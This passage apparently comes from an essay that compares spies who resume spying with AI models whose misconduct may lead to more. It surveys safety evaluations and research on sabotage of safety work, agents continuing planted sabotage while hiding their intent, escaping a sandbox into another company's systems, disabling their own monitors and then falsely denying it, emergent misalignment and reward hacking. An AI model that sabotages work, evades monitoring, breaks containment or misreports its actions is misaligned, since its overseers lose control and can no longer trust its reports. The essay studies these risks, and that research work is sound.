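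| Break | Likely prompt | What he could still deliver | What the handlers did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, 1981 | Wife's discovery | More than before | Nothing known | Went to the KGB after 4½ years |
| Hanssen, 1991 | Hunt for a spy, Soviet collapse | Plenty, with some effort | Had left an open invitation | Tried the GRU after 19 months, resumed after 7½ years |
| Prime, 1977 | Strain of the work | Photographs he had kept | Waited, then called him in | Delivered the film, refused to seek new access |
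| Pitts, 1992 | Unclear | FBI information | Held money for him | Agreed to spy for false Russians in 1995 |
| Metsavas, 2013 | Savings, wish to leave the army | Military secrets | Revealed that they had his father | Carried on until his arrest |
| Lipka, after leaving the NSA | Lost access, then chose to end contact | Papers he had kept | Left him alone | Silent for about 20 years, then offered papers to a false Russian |
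| Hall, after the war | Unclear; his motive may have faded | Little or nothing after he changed fields | Unclear | No known return to spying |

Only Metsavas clearly stayed because of pressure from his handlers. In most of the other cases, the service waited or did nothing, as the earlier game predicts it will when a spy might still be useful.

The breaks differ most in who made the next approach. Hanssen was the only one of these men who contacted a foreign service again unprompted. The Soviets called Prime back, and the FBI approached Pitts and Lipka. This suggests that when spies resume after a long break, it is often because someone approached them, and that some who have stopped would not start again if left alone.

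Spies also seem more likely to resume if they still have something to deliver. Hanssen, Prime and Pitts all had material or access when they resumed, and so did Lipka when he made his offer. Hall, who had moved to a field with few secrets, is not known to have spied again. But Lipka kept his papers for two decades without trying to sell them, so having material was not enough by itself to make him resume.

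Seven breaks by six men are far too few to estimate a rate. Like every list of known spies, the table also leaves out anyone who stopped and was never found.

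## Whether one misaligned action by an AI system leads to more

To test whether one misaligned action leads to more, researchers can copy an AI system exactly, give one copy a record of misconduct and the other a clean record, and compare what the two do next. This comes close to an experiment that is impossible with a human spy, such as rerunning Robert Hanssen's career without his first package to the GRU to see whether he would have become a spy anyway. The answer matters because companies now use AI agents to carry out long tasks, such as programming, with little supervision, and some of these agents have deceived their users or disabled safeguards.

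### Three routes to a second act

These AI systems are language models, programs that produce text, including computer code and commands, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A model's behavior depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training. The context is the text the model is working from, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. A run is one task from start to finish. When a run ends, the context normally disappears and the weights are unchanged.

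One misaligned action can therefore lead to, or at least precede, another in three ways.

In the disposition route, the model's weights already make it likely to misbehave in certain circumstances. It misbehaves when it meets those circumstances, and again if they continue or recur. The first act is evidence of the tendency but does not cause the second.

In the context route, a record of the model's wrongdoing goes into the context, so the model predicts its next step from a text in which it has already cheated or lied. Such a text is more likely to continue with cheating or lying, just as a story about a thief is more likely to include another theft. The effect lasts only as long as the record stays in the context.

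In the training route, the model commits the act during training and earns a reward for it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make similar acts more likely, which may also change the model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Every later run starts from the changed weights.

The disposition route corresponds to the criminologists' stable disposition, while the context and training routes are forms of state dependence. The three routes are hard to separate in a spy, because he carries his memories, habits and character from one delivery to the next. With a model, researchers can clear the context and keep the weights, or change the weights and keep the context.

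### Misconduct that nobody prompted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested how models behave when they help with AI safety research. A model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe without anyone noticing. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and completes a whole task without human intervention. Other models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed the results. None of the four models tested, all made by Anthropic, started any sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests, which found no clear sabotage in four older models.

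If each trial is independent, finding nothing in 297 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The models could also tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

In one run of UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the tests, reviewed all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in only 10 of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

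If the 19 actions had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18 different runs. The difference between the models explains only a little of the clustering. If Mythos 5 was responsible for the other 17 actions, all within its 43 runs, distributing each model's actions at random among its own runs would still give about 16 runs with an incident. A run that contained one unsanctioned action was therefore more likely than others to contain another, which is what the context route would produce. But the disposition route would produce the same pattern if some tasks offered more opportunity than others, just as thefts in an office cluster among the clerks who are willing to steal, even if stealing once doesn't make a clerk more likely to steal again.

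An AI system may also take several misaligned actions as part of a single plan. In 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. An agent trying to solve a test might break a dozen rules without any violation making the next more likely, because each is a step towards the same answer.

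Training can produce this kind of disposition unintentionally. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and it apparently kept trying even when it ran into the limits of its sandbox.

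### Carrying on someone else's sabotage

AISI tested the context route by giving models a false history. A separate model produced realistic transcripts of a research agent sabotaging its work, including the agent's reasoning. The testers cut each transcript off partway through and gave it to the model under test as the record of the task so far. They checked whether the model pointed out and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

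| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Carried on sabotage already begun | Hid its intent, when carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Never | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Never | 0% | – |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the model mentioned sabotage in its reasoning but presented its work as harmless. It covers only transcripts that already included reasoning about sabotage. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often.

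In three of the four models, a history of sabotage raised the rate of sabotage from undetectable to a few per cent. The testers chose the history, so differences in the models' characters can't explain the rise.

The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts contained both an intention to sabotage and an act of sabotage, and a model might treat a stated intention as something like an instruction. Testers could separate the two effects by using a transcript in which the agent had done the same damage by accident.

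Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, so a bad record does not have to lead to more misconduct. The effect was small even for Mythos Preview. If each agent in a series took over from the last and had a 7% chance of continuing the sabotage, only about one case in 200 would continue through two handovers.

A model that started the sabotage itself may continue it at a much higher rate. AISI's models were given plans that they had never come up with in the unprompted tests. When a model begins sabotage unprompted, something in the situation has presumably triggered it, and that trigger will usually still be present at the next step.

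### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Cognitive dissonance in people is supposed to work by changing what they believe, and Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the same change in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They asked the model to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic in statistics. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin as a leader, using its broad knowledge of him and the world. In half of the 900 trials in their second experiment, they told the model it could choose freely which essay to write, but hinted that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they told it which essay to write.

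| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings are in standard deviations from the overall average. The essays had a very large effect, which was larger when the model appeared to have a choice, especially for the essays in Putin's favour. Another model rated the essays for quality, and differences in quality didn't explain the result.

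Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may be what they call a context window effect. Text that praises Putin tends to keep praising him, whoever or whatever produces it. But they argue that this effect would be the same whether or not the model had a choice, so they take the difference between the two conditions as a sign that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a self.

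That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. The offer of a choice is part of the text the program is given. Readers would expect a writer who volunteered to praise Putin to have a higher opinion of him than a writer who was ordered to. A program that predicts text could have learned the same expectation without having a self.

The model also fits the theory oddly well. Free choice made no detectable difference to the students in the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, so GPT-4o behaved more like the people in psychology textbooks than the students did. Its training text must include many descriptions of the classic experiments, so it may have been reproducing the behavior they describe.

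Whatever the explanation, the experiment shows that a model's own output can strongly affect its later answers in the same conversation, even when the model is told to ignore that output. The essay would have no effect in a new conversation, because it would no longer be in the context, whereas a spy who has talked himself into something still believes it the next day. The experiment also measured ratings rather than conduct, so it can't show whether a model that had excused one bad act would commit another.

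### Weakened monitoring and a false denial

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent removed a monitor and then falsely told the user that it had not. Both incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

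The denial looks like a second misaligned action that grew out of the first, since an agent can't falsely deny removing a monitor unless it has removed one. In this it resembles a spy hiding what he has done. But an agent might also make the same false statement because it lost track of what it had done, or because it tends to report that everything went as the user wanted. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence and that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

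Researchers could narrow this down by giving copies of the agent a record in which somebody else had removed the monitor, then asking whether the monitor was still in place. If the copies gave a false answer just as often, hiding their own misconduct could not be the reason.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model it trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Two breaches late in a run may therefore both result from a forgotten instruction, even if the first had no effect on the second.

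### Training on bad examples

The strongest evidence that misconduct can spread comes from experiments that change a model's weights. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment".

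This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that both the content of the answers and the apparent intent behind them matter.

These experiments don't show that one bad act leads to another. Researchers chose thousands of bad examples and trained the models on them, rather than waiting for the models to misbehave. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) kept the number of examples at 6,000 and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice, or 1,500 examples, was subtly wrong, and when three quarters of the code was insecure. A single rewarded misdeed would presumably have had no visible effect.

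Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active after training on bad advice, and turned each one up to see its effect. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. The strongest normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

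One explanation is that the model first learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text in its original training. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four models whose weights are public. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

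If this is right, the training route depends partly on the disposition route, because training on bad examples only has to strengthen a tendency that the model has already learned but rarely shows.

### How easily retraining reverses it

Emergent misalignment also seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level.

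In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are less confident about this kind of result. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from the next round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

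The researchers studied one small model, mostly on one subject, so they haven't shown that answer length explains OpenAI's result. They did reproduce emergent misalignment. They also hoped to learn whether a model that has been misaligned before is easier to misalign again, which would be a very direct form of state dependence, but their results depended too much on answer length to settle the question.

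Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on which questions researchers ask and which model judges the answers. Two models with similar rates may misbehave in quite different ways.

### Rewarded cheating

Reward hacking is closer to a model's own misconduct. It means getting a high score in training by gaming the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's real training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at AISI with four models whose weights are public, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

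The researchers trained the models on programming problems that a model could pass by cheating. In one version of the experiment, they described the loopholes in the instructions but told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the loopholes. They also gave some models the same training with the loopholes closed. A study of state dependence needs this comparison because the models differ only in whether they could cheat and be rewarded for it.

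All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the loopholes, and most then did worse on some of the misalignment tests. In the version with documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues trained each of them twice.

| Model | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
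| Olmo 7B, second run | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first row, nearly all of the misalignment comes from one of the six tests, and the other five average 2.4%. The larger model became significantly more misaligned than its counterpart that had no chance to cheat. The result for the smaller model is less clear, because its counterpart also drifted towards misalignment.

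For two of the four models, including the larger Olmo, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before the model had earned any reward for cheating. Anthropic had found no such effect. So some of the misalignment that appears to follow from rewarded cheating may come from training on documents about cheating.

Wang and colleagues also found a limited effect. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the team's main test of misalignment. Rewarded cheating seems to make some other misconduct more likely, but the size of the increase and the kind of misconduct vary greatly from model to model.

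### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Developers can reduce the broader misalignment that comes from training on a bad act by changing how the training text presents that act. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," before each bad example, then removed it before testing the model. The model still wrote insecure code, but its broader misalignment almost disappeared.

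A harmless version of the experiment shows how this works. The researchers trained a model on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the instruction during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish answers likely, so training didn't have to change the weights much to produce them. The instruction didn't mention capitals, so the model learned to use them in general.

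Similarly, an instruction to be evil explains the insecure code, so training no longer has to make the model more villainous in general. This would also explain why Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code.

The effect resembles Festinger and Carlsmith's prediction that people change their beliefs less when a large payment explains what they did. As far as anyone knows, the model feels no discomfort, so the similarity may be superficial.

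Inoculation has limits. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, and they could not explain why. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues argue that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out the behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses to comply. The developer also has to know roughly what misconduct to name, which is difficult if nobody has noticed that kind of cheating.

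### Which human causes have a counterpart

Of the explanations for why spies continue, self-justification has the closest counterpart in models. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the positions in essays it had written, and the inoculation experiments show that the apparent reason for an act affects how widely it influences a model's other behavior. In neither case did a model excuse its own past misconduct and then repeat it, as the theory says spies do.

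Although a training reward resembles a payment, it works by changing the model's weights after the act, and the model need not expect or want anything. A spy, by contrast, looks forward to the next payment. The reward hacking experiments test whether rewarded misconduct spreads, but not whether a model comes to depend on rewards as Aldrich Ames depended on cash.

The evidence on fear of exposure is only suggestive. The agent that denied removing a monitor may have been trying to avoid discovery, and so may Mythos Preview, which tended to present sabotage as harmless work. To test this, researchers would have to vary how likely the earlier misconduct was to be discovered and see whether that affected what the model did next, which none of these experiments did.

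None of these studies tested handler leverage either, by having someone threaten to reveal what a model had done or win its loyalty over many months. A model that starts each run with an empty context would be hard to control this way, but an agent that keeps a lasting memory of its past work might be easier.

### What a single incident is evidence of

An incident is most informative about the rest of the same run. Whatever set off the first act is probably still present, and the context now also contains a record of the act. Further misconduct is more likely through either the disposition or the context route, so an observer can stop the run without knowing which is at work. In AISI's hacking tests, the ten runs with an incident contained nine further unsanctioned actions, almost one per run, compared with an overall average of about one for every six runs.

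The agent's account of what happened is also less reliable after an incident, as OpenAI's case shows. Restarting the task with a clean context would remove the influence of the record but not change the agent's disposition.

When an employer catches a spy, the employee at the next desk is not much more likely to be one. A misaligned action in one run of a model is stronger evidence about the model's other runs, because another run is more like the same employee on another day, with no memory of the incident. AISI acted on this basis when it ended all its runs within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

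The fewer runs someone has checked, the more one incident should raise the estimate of misconduct in other runs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its model misbehaves in one run in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves in one run in 100. If the first run it checks contains misconduct, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 92%. If it checks 10,000 runs and finds exactly one case, it can practically rule out the higher rate, which would have produced about 100 cases. News reports of an incident seldom include the number of runs checked, so they usually show little more than that the rate isn't zero.

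An incident is better evidence of how a model will behave on similar tasks than of how it will behave on others. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, so the same models might behave better in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues found that their misaligned models misbehaved more when a question was formatted like the training examples.

Separate runs can also influence each other. During the Hugging Face incident, the models unexpectedly began communicating with one another. When agents exchange messages or work on the same files, one agent's misconduct can enter another's context, much as AISI's transcripts did.

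We can infer least from a single incident about a model's successors, because the developer may have changed the weights a great deal. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 continued 3% of the sabotage it inherited and Opus 4.7 continued none. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, OpenAI's later model Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). So an incident can lead to safer models if the developer notices it and responds.

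If the misconduct earned a reward in training and nobody noticed, the next model may learn it the same way. A good test score would not rule this out. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but their toxic persona feature had become more active.
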